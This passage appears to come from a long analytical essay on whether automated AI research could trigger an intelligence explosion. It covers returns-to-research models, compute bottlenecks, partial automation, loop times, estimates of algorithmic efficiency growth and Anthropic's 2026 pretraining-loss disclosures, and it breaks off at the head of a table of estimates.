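With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. With λ at 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long. After ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, the doubling time has halved in the first case and doubled in the second. On paper, efficiency in the first case reaches infinity, but this takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling, or seven and a half years if the first doubling takes six months. So an intelligence explosion in this technical sense could start quite slowly.

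Forethought illustrates the condition with a single AI that writes one research paper a month, where two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling needs 6 papers and the third needs 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling needs only 3 papers and each later one needs 50% more than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the first the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

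The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the rate of acceleration also depends on λ. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last when λ is 0.6, and 0.89 times as long when no work is duplicated. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, which would be 1.1 in the case where λ is 0.6. Growth accelerates when r is above 1 under either definition, but the two values can't be compared directly.

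### How scarce compute limits the speed-up

Setting effort equal to the number of AI researchers leaves out the chips they need for experiments. Economists often describe inputs that can only partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this to AI research. Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is the labour of people and AI, all starting at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1. In that case L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with compute fixed at 1, Y cannot rise above 2^(−1/ρ) however much labour is added.

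The table shows how much faster progress becomes when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Aschenbrenner forecast that about a million times the research effort would make progress ten times as fast. In this model, that requires a ρ of about −0.3 or higher. His tenfold figure is therefore conservative if labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily, but impossible if they do so as poorly as labour and machinery do in American manufacturing, where one estimate puts ρ at about −0.4.

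The equal weights are also an assumption. With ρ at −0.2, a weight of 0.7 on compute would lower the maximum from 32 to about 6, and a weight of 0.3 would raise it to about 400.

A ceiling on the pace of progress also ends any acceleration. Once progress is close to the maximum, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, while new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows down. With fixed compute and a negative ρ, then, no software intelligence explosion lasts forever. Epoch AI once argued that with a ρ of −0.4, it would die out within a single order of magnitude.

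Forethought thinks that estimates from other industries make the limit look too tight. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise to use whatever input is plentiful, and AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise in days. There are also several routes to better AI, such as improving the software tools around a model, and some need few large experiments.

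These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed numbers. But a formula that nobody has tested over such a range could understate the bottleneck as easily as overstate it.

The most important objection is that chips matter to research only as a means of running experiments. If efficiency gains proportionally reduce the compute each experiment needs, the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers. Both inputs then rise with A, so the ceiling disappears whatever the value of ρ, and the r condition applies again.

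A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. If companies use better algorithms to train more powerful models, the number of such experiments they can run does not increase. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of these experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. That is some evidence against a severe bottleneck. But companies were also hiring quickly, and without a bottleneck the extra researchers might have sped up progress.

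*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they must. Forethought tentatively estimated a 10% to 40% chance of at least five orders of magnitude of software gains in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

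### When AI can do only part of the research

The r condition also assumes that AI does every research task. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model the case where it does only some of them. They treat production as many tasks that are all necessary, so output depends mostly on the least productive ones. Machines can make the automated tasks almost free, but the tasks that people still do then account for most of the cost and limit total output.

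In the 1960s, William Baumol noticed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Farming has become much more productive and now accounts for a small part of national income, while many services that improve slowly account for more. Aghion and colleagues write that growth ends up limited "by what is essential and yet hard to improve".

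In one growth model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Almost all tasks are eventually automated, yet the economy grows at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of national income. Automating the steps in research can also fail to produce explosive growth for the same reason. According to New Things Under the Sun (2022), a website that explains economic research, fully automating invention leads to rapidly accelerating growth, but growth stays steady if people still have to do parts that matter enough.

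*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to AI companies and reaches a less restrictive conclusion. It starts from a weakness in Jones's equation, which just adds up researchers. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one.

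Tadepalli therefore separates two things that better AI technology brings. Efficiency is the research output that a unit of compute supplies on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) below 1. When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. A self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips and staff then requires both of these conditions:

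- Efficiency: λ × η is greater than β.
- Capability: λ × μ / (1 − σ) is greater than β.

The efficiency condition reduces to the familiar r > 1 when η is 1. The capability condition concerns the most a company could produce with unlimited AI labour. If people must still do a tenth of the tasks and no task can replace any other, the limit is ten times what those people could produce alone. The limit rises to a hundred times when σ is 0.5, because the company can partly make up for scarce human work with more of the work AI does well.

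Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains can make up for a shortage of the other. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more kinds of tasks, research speeds up only until people become the bottleneck. Growth then slows as ideas get harder to find. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread a fixed AI workforce, running on the same chips, across more tasks. A fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential progress when ideas get harder to find.

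In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though some tasks always remain for people. Aghion and colleagues found steady growth instead because, in their example, machines take over tasks at a constant yearly rate. In Tadepalli's model, faster AI progress also speeds up automation, so the human share of tasks can shrink quickly enough that it never holds research back for long.

The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for experiments, so scarce compute could still stop the process even if both conditions hold. It also treats AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient, although such judgement is central to some other forecasts. When Tadepalli set the model's parameters from published estimates, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but the paper explicitly says this is not the probability of an explosion.

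### How long it takes to go round the loop

Aschenbrenner conceded that one bottleneck is the months a large training run takes. If each generation of AI has to wait for such a run, progress cannot accelerate freely even with a high r. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Some improvements, such as better tools around a finished model, need no new training run.

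The equations above treat feedback as continuous, as though each tiny gain immediately made research faster. Ord considers what changes when improvement comes in steps, as it does in reality, and calls the length of a step the generation time. If the generation time has any minimum, however short, only finitely many steps fit before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so ability cannot become infinite by that date, however large the gains are.

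Infinite growth in a finite time therefore requires the loops to shorten fast enough that infinitely many of them take a finite total time. If the loops take one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they add up to two years, and even a fixed gain from each loop produces infinite growth in that time. If they take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so no gain per loop is large enough.

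Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on a particular date. In this kind of growth, the rate keeps rising but the total stays finite at every date. Jones-style equations with a constant exponent cannot produce it, because any faster-than-exponential growth in them reaches infinity in finite time. Ord argues that it becomes the normal outcome once the feedback loop takes time. For example, AI ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue in this pattern indefinitely without reaching infinity, though people might take the rising rate as a sign that infinity was approaching.

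Ord doubts that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main phase of model training takes months. AI can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but repeated redesigns around the same model would probably soon yield little. He sketches a plausible path on which growth begins at the exponential pace people can manage, then accelerates as AI shortens the loop. When the loop can get no shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential and eventually levels off.

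The process can still be fast. If the shortest possible loop took one month and each loop doubled efficiency, a company's efficiency would grow about 4,000-fold, or 3.6 orders of magnitude, every year. Ord points out that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast. His result rules out a mathematical infinity under realistic conditions, but few people in the debate expected one anyway. The result is more useful as a guide to what to measure, because AI companies know how long their loops take and could report it.

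### Several loops at once

Cunningham and colleagues draw the system as a diagram in which each quantity is a node. Each arrow has a strength, which is the percentage by which the quantity it points to rises when the quantity it starts from rises by 1%. Multiplying the strengths around a loop gives the strength of that loop, and adding the strengths of the loops gives the total effect of efficiency on its own improvement. Growth sustains itself when this total is above 1.

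Their basic diagram has two loops. Efficiency affects its own improvement directly, with strength 1 − β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Efficiency also raises AI capabilities, which produce further improvements. In Jones's equation with fully automated research, this second loop has strength λ. The total is 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, so the simple condition is a special case of theirs.

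More generally, they write the condition as a product of three factors that must exceed 1: the returns to research (r), the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms. An r above 1 is therefore not enough while people still do much of the research. If r were 2 and the other two factors multiplied to 0.3, the product would be 0.6, and the feedback loop could not accelerate progress on its own. The simpler condition, r > 1, assumes that the other two factors multiply to 1, as they do when AI does all the research and effort rises in step with efficiency.

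The strengths can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of model training that it is good at optimising and then stalls on the rest. Suppose that training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Someone who measured the loop early in the spurt could reasonably conclude that growth was self-sustaining, even though it might stall a few months later.

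Algorithms that help more at larger scale create a similar limit. In an extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. A company with 100 units of compute gets a capability of 1,000 when efficiency is 10, and 10,000 when efficiency is 100. At an efficiency of 1,000 it still gets only 10,000, because it lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Even brilliant automated researchers would then need more chips to make further progress. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because companies were scaling up, and might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

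The slower loops through the economy, in which better AI pays for more chips, can also sustain themselves or die out. New Things Under the Sun gives an example in which robots do the inventing. Each step up in technology takes twice as much inventing as the last, but it also lets the economy build ten times as many robots, so each step takes a fifth as long. If the number of robots less than doubled at each step, progress would slow. Such a loop can therefore keep going even when a software-only loop cannot.

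### A large gain without a self-sustaining loop

Even if r is below 1, automating research could produce a very large burst of progress. The condition determines whether the pace rises or falls after automation, not how high it is at the start. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and efficiency doubles in the first month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in just under a year. In the second year, it would rise only about fourfold.

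The burst comes from the jump in effort. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, then r is 0.8, and automation that multiplies research effort by 1,000 immediately makes progress about 16 times as fast. Efficiency that had been growing by half an OOM a year would then gain about 4.5 OOMs in the first year and 2.2 in the second, slowing throughout. The first year's gain is almost as large as the 5 OOMs that Aschenbrenner forecast, even though the loop is not self-sustaining.

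Scarce compute could make the burst much smaller. If a shortage of chips for experiments limited the initial speed-up to threefold, and adding AI researchers then had no further effect, the same calculation would give about 0.9 OOMs in the first year and 0.4 in the second. The size of the burst therefore depends more on how much compute research needs than on whether r is slightly above or below 1.

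Research effort might also increase gradually. Forethought notes that the first AI able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Their research output would grow as efficiency gains reduced the computation needed.

### What theory alone cannot settle

The models show which quantities matter, but their conclusions are extremely sensitive to the values of those quantities. With β at 0.5, growth accelerates without limit if λ is 0.6 and gradually slows if λ is 0.4. Over the first two doublings, however, the doubling time would fall by only 13% in the first case and rise by only 15% in the second. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are far too noisy to reliably detect a change of that size.

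Ord shows that more precise measurement would not be enough either. If the equation's exponent can vary, no measurement over a limited range can establish whether growth will reach infinity, because a weak stretch can be followed by a strong one, or the reverse. Returns above 1 today are evidence for an explosion but do not guarantee one.

Returns must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should lie just above human level, since humans are presumably only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. Ord agrees that the limit could be far higher, but adds that progress might stall well below it because of poor training data or flaws in the AI that starts the process. The equations include neither kind of limit unless a modeler adds it.

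It is also unclear how far an explosion in A would imply an explosion in intelligence. In most of these models, A measures how many AI researchers the chips can run, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He treats it as a lower limit on what might happen, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

AI companies were adding staff and chips at the same time, so it is unclear from the record whether algorithms improved mainly because of the researchers or because of the experiments that the extra chips made possible. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would be much more likely if the researchers were the main cause.

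## How fast compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown

Aschenbrenner's forecast assumed that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, every year. Outsiders have reasonably good figures for compute up to 2024 but much worse ones for efficiency. Recent central estimates of efficiency growth range from about 2.5-fold to 20-fold a year. Over four years, efficiency would grow about 40-fold at the lower rate and 160,000-fold at the higher.

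### Measuring an efficiency trend

To measure growth in algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a level of performance, such as a benchmark score, and find the model that reached it with the least training compute in each year. They plot those amounts on a logarithmic scale against time, and the slope of a line fitted to the points gives the rate of progress. If the least compute was 10²⁴ FLOP in one year and 10²³ FLOP two years later, efficiency grew tenfold in two years, or half an OOM a year.

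The method needs a training compute figure, a performance score and a release date for every model. Companies often keep the compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Few models score exactly at the chosen performance level, so researchers include any within a narrow band around it, and even then many of the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in a review of these estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

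The alternative is to fit one equation relating compute, performance and time to all the models at once. This uses more of the data, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the equation is wrong.

Researchers first measured gains in algorithmic efficiency in image recognition, and Aschenbrenner relied partly on that work. The best-known study of language models, led by Anson Ho in 2024, found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI now puts the 95% confidence interval for that figure at 1.5 to 64. The study also assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which one of its authors has since called clearly false. Parker Whitfill of METR argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

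### Why one estimate is sixfold and another 2.5-fold

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the short life of benchmarks with the stitching method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and k is how much capability rises with compute. The term b covers everything else, mostly the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb, a company can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

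Estimating k required models that differed only in compute. Meta's LLaMA models fit well because Meta trained several sizes in each generation by the same method. Across three generations, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

The least certain part of the estimate is the slope k. The three LLaMA generations gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which imply efficiency gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times a year. A lower k means that extra compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the 0.12 from LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to drop it. With statistical uncertainty included, their range runs from 1 to 50 times a year. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of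 the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9 times a year. All of these figures apply a slope measured at one company that publishes its models to companies that don't.

Cunningham and colleagues give a much lower figure, in a footnote that cites no source for it. They say the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, which works out at about 2.55-fold a year.

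The table compares these rates, and Epoch AI's own best guess, with Aschenbrenner's assumption.

| | Growth in efficiency per year | OOMs per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.55-fold | 0.41 | 42-fold |
| The 2024 study of language models | 3-fold | 0.48 | 81-fold |
| Aschenbrenner's assumption | 3.2-fold | 0.5 | 100-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 0.78 | 1,300-fold |
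| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 10-fold | 1 | 10,000-fold |

The gap arises partly because the studies hold different measures of performance fixed. The 700-fold figure uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Ho and colleagues use benchmarks of mathematics, coding and reasoning. A company can raise a model's benchmark scores by training it on well-chosen examples, or by training a finished model further on practice problems, without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. GPT-2's level also takes little compute to reach, and some of the best modern methods only help in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues write that a fuller measure would include abilities beyond text prediction and the effects of scale.

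The benchmark-based rates therefore already include some of the gains that Aschenbrenner counted separately as unhobbling. Early reasoning models, for example, were worth roughly a tenfold saving in compute on science and maths benchmarks. Forethought's total, which counts unhobbling separately, is about 40-fold a year. Multiplying its 4.5-fold rate for compute by Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate gives 27-fold, and multiplying it by Epoch AI's tenfold rate gives 45-fold. These totals are fairly close, given how rough the inputs are. Adding unhobbling to the sixfold rate would count some of the gains twice.

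Epoch AI's tenfold estimate is a rough guess, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Aschenbrenner's forecast uses half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, which is towards the low end of that interval. His figure is reasonable for pretraining alone but probably too low for everything a company does to improve a model.

### Growth in compute

The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That is 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, somewhat faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. At that rate, training compute would grow by a factor of 256 to 625 over four years. The total stock of AI chips grows more slowly, by a factor of about 3.3 a year, or around 120 over four years. The largest training runs have therefore been using a growing share of the chips or running for longer, and neither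 can continue indefinitely.

Researchers have used public filings to estimate what several companies spend on research compute, but not how that spending changes over time. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, though investors still pay for much of the spending. Meta expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026), and tripling that twice would bring it above $1.2 trillion a year.

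If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency accounts for 38% of the orders of magnitude gained at the rate based on GPT-2, 54% at Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, and 61% at a tenfold rate. It is therefore still reasonable to describe compute and efficiency as roughly equal drivers up to about 2025, although nobody can say which was larger.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which was released earlier the same year. The article reports that every previous numbered GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before, though Epoch AI's estimates allow for smaller jumps. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so the long-run trend is weak evidence about the period that matters most to the forecast.

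### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Some of the missing data became public on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's losses in November and proposed that companies set common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan argued that loss alone would make a poor limit.

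Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the same day that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

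By Epoch AI's estimate, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP three years after GPT-4 would have used only 2.5 to 12.5 times as much compute as GPT-4, or growth of 1.4 to 2.3 times a year. Over the same three years, Aschenbrenner's half OOM a year would have given 32 times as much compute, and the historical rate of 4.5 times a year about 90 times.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, which requires a 26-fold yearly gain in effective compute. If physical compute grew only 1.4- to 2.3-fold a year, efficiency had to grow about 11- to 19-fold. This calculation is rough because it compares models from two companies and assumes that capability only kept to its earlier trend. But it makes Epoch AI's guess of tenfold yearly efficiency growth look more plausible than the threefold estimate from 2024.

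The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the 10²⁶ figure includes the training that follows pretraining. The statement covers only "most" models, so it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, using more, as Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from chips and profit margins, pointed out in a reply. If those two did use more, the strongest Claude models may have stayed much closer to the old compute trend than the typical Claude model.

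Anthropic has some interest in this story because it suggests that its researchers are unusually good. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. But looking good was probably not the company's only motive, because he acknowledged that publishing the figure would hurt it somewhat competitively, and he used the figure to argue for a stricter rule. Laws in California and New York apply their main duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold ten times lower, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

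Kaplan's figures show something else that a count of two drivers misses. Reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results, can add a great deal of ability without changing pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports these figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability (AECI) |
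|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 was far more capable. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored below o1 on capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability score rose from 130 to 140.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concluded from OpenAI's curve that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

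Pretraining then started to improve again. OpenAI's losses have fallen a lot since GPT-5.3, and Anthropic's fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model by early December. In September Opus 5.5, from a smaller line of models, had a loss of 0.243, below Fable 5's 0.250 in June, as we would expect if pretraining methods had improved. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and tested the models on a fairly small sample of text.

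Even when loss really falls, it is hard to tell how much ability has improved. METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026 as before, but that the Epoch index had not accelerated nearly as much.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of more capable models did fairly well, but his graph of effective compute left out unhobbling, which he could not quantify. Unhobbling seems to have been responsible for much of the progress from 2023 to 2025.

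Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The size of a single training run has become a poor measure of both a model's ability and the total compute a company used to develop it. Some of the apparent efficiency of the final run comes from compute the company used earlier.

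### Better data, cheaper copies and secret methods

A tenfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency seems suspiciously fast. At that rate, DeepSeek's V3 model, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain came from data, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for this. Companies used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, look for the best mixture of sources, and add text and exercises written by other models. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

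The other part of Epoch AI's explanation is scale-dependent innovations, which may let companies collect new efficiency gains just by scaling up old ideas.

Better data is a real improvement because it produces a more capable model from the same chips, but it makes the efficiency trend a less reliable guide to general ability. If a company chooses data that resembles the tasks in popular benchmarks, its models' scores improve faster than their usefulness on other tasks. Epoch AI thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, because models generalise to some extent. Such targeting may partly explain the gap between the 2.55-fold rate for predicting text and the sixfold rate for benchmarks, though post-training and scale could also explain it.

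The source of the efficiency gains also matters for the forecast. If they came from better algorithms, automated researchers would need to be good at inventing algorithms to continue them. If they came from data, AI that writes good exercises and checks the answers might be enough. Epoch AI mentions the possibility of an intelligence explosion driven by better training environments. Such work would run into different limits, such as a shortage of tasks whose answers a computer can check.

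Distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a larger model called BERT with 3% of its training compute. Such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also only helps to reach a level of ability that an existing model has already reached.

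Trends in the lowest cost of matching an old level of performance may be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, because much of the fall in cost may come from followers, who can use methods that the leaders have already proved. Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. An intelligence explosion would need the leaders to keep finding new abilities with nobody ahead of them to learn from.

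Ho and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by removing distilled models and looking only at models that were the best of their time. Their estimate was still sixfold, which suggests copying is not the whole explanation. But outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled. Epoch AI, for example, thinks there is some chance OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

A company can measure progress at the frontier more directly. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company that trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company calculates from last year's scaling curve that last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well, so efficiency has grown about threefold. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this. These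 calculations measure progress on new abilities, not reductions in the compute needed to reproduce old ones. Davidson thinks they slightly overstate the gains to expect in an intelligence explosion on fixed chips, because the new model also had more compute.

Companies rarely publish figures on how fast their compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders also see the best models late. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's. By November it had another with a loss of 0.225, which scored 186.3 on AECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

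Secrecy biases the estimates as well as delaying them. If analysts overestimate a recent model's compute, they attribute too much progress to compute and too little to efficiency. For example, if their figure for a 2026 model's compute is three times too high but their figure for a 2023 model is right, an apparent sixfold annual gain in efficiency would really be 8.7-fold. Errors of this size are quite possible. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov halved an earlier estimate of the chips behind the Claude Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s to 25,000.

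### Whether the growth can continue

Training compute is already approaching a physical limit, the number of chips available. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, so it would have had to use around half of them for three months while also needing chips to serve users and run experiments. To make a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company needs to increase its computing capacity tenfold each year, which Josh You called unrealistic. Doing so every three years requires a nearly fivefold increase each year, which he thought might be feasible.

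Even that is faster than the 3.3-fold yearly growth in chips. Once the largest runs can't take a larger share of the chip stock, their compute can grow only about as fast as the stock, or 0.52 OOMs a year, which is also Aschenbrenner's assumption. Limits on power and capital could slow growth further, as could a decision to slow down. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

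The efficiency trend has no such obvious ceiling nearby, but some of its sources are probably one-time gains. A company can switch from raw web text to carefully filtered text only once. Learning to train models to reason brought a large gain, and the next one has to come from something else. But people could have made the same argument in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year after it, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have underestimated later progress. Their test for such accelerations is not very reliable, since it detected one in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

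Kaplan expects the gains to continue. He wrote that as research becomes more productive, a developer that did not limit the speed of its internal research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for any single run. The 2026 models make this more plausible.

Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better methods alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the recent pace. This assumes that methods would improve as fast as before, which might not be true if the supply of chips for experiments also stopped growing.

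## Estimates of the returns to AI research from historical data

Aschenbrenner estimated the returns to research, r, from two rough figures. Over four years, algorithms had become about 100 times as efficient, while the number of researchers had grown perhaps tenfold. When both grow steadily, r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Two OOMs of efficiency divided by one OOM of researchers gives an r of 2. Automated research on a fixed stock of chips accelerates if r is above 1, and his estimate seemed comfortably above that.

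But the researchers also had many more chips. Suppose, for illustration, that experiment compute grew 100-fold over the same four years, and that compute and labour count equally. Total research input then grew by the square root of 10 × 100, or about 32-fold (1.5 OOMs), and r falls to 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3. That value applies to a company that keeps adding both compute and labour. If the stock of chips is fixed, only labour grows, and because labour has half the weight, r is effectively about 0.67. Each doubling of efficiency would then take longer than the last, and the feedback loop would fade.

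Both answers use the same hundredfold gain and differ only in how much of it they attribute to chips. If better algorithms also proportionally reduce the compute needed per experiment, the number of experiments rises along with the number of AI researchers, and the figure of 1.3 applies again. Published estimates use better data, but most rely on a version of the same division and have the same problem.

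### Estimates from separate fields

*Estimating Idea Production*, a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, fits Jones's equation to efficiency data for several kinds of software. It measures research effort by the number of researchers in each field. Its central estimate of the returns to research in computer vision is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimate for computer chess is 0.8.

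In March 2025, Forethought based its own estimate on these figures and added one for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm had improved by 28% a year on large problems over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year. These rates give an r of about 4, which Forethought said to treat with particular caution.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated the returns to research on language models, the kind of software that matters most here. The table lists their estimate with the others, including two from 2026. The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

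| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
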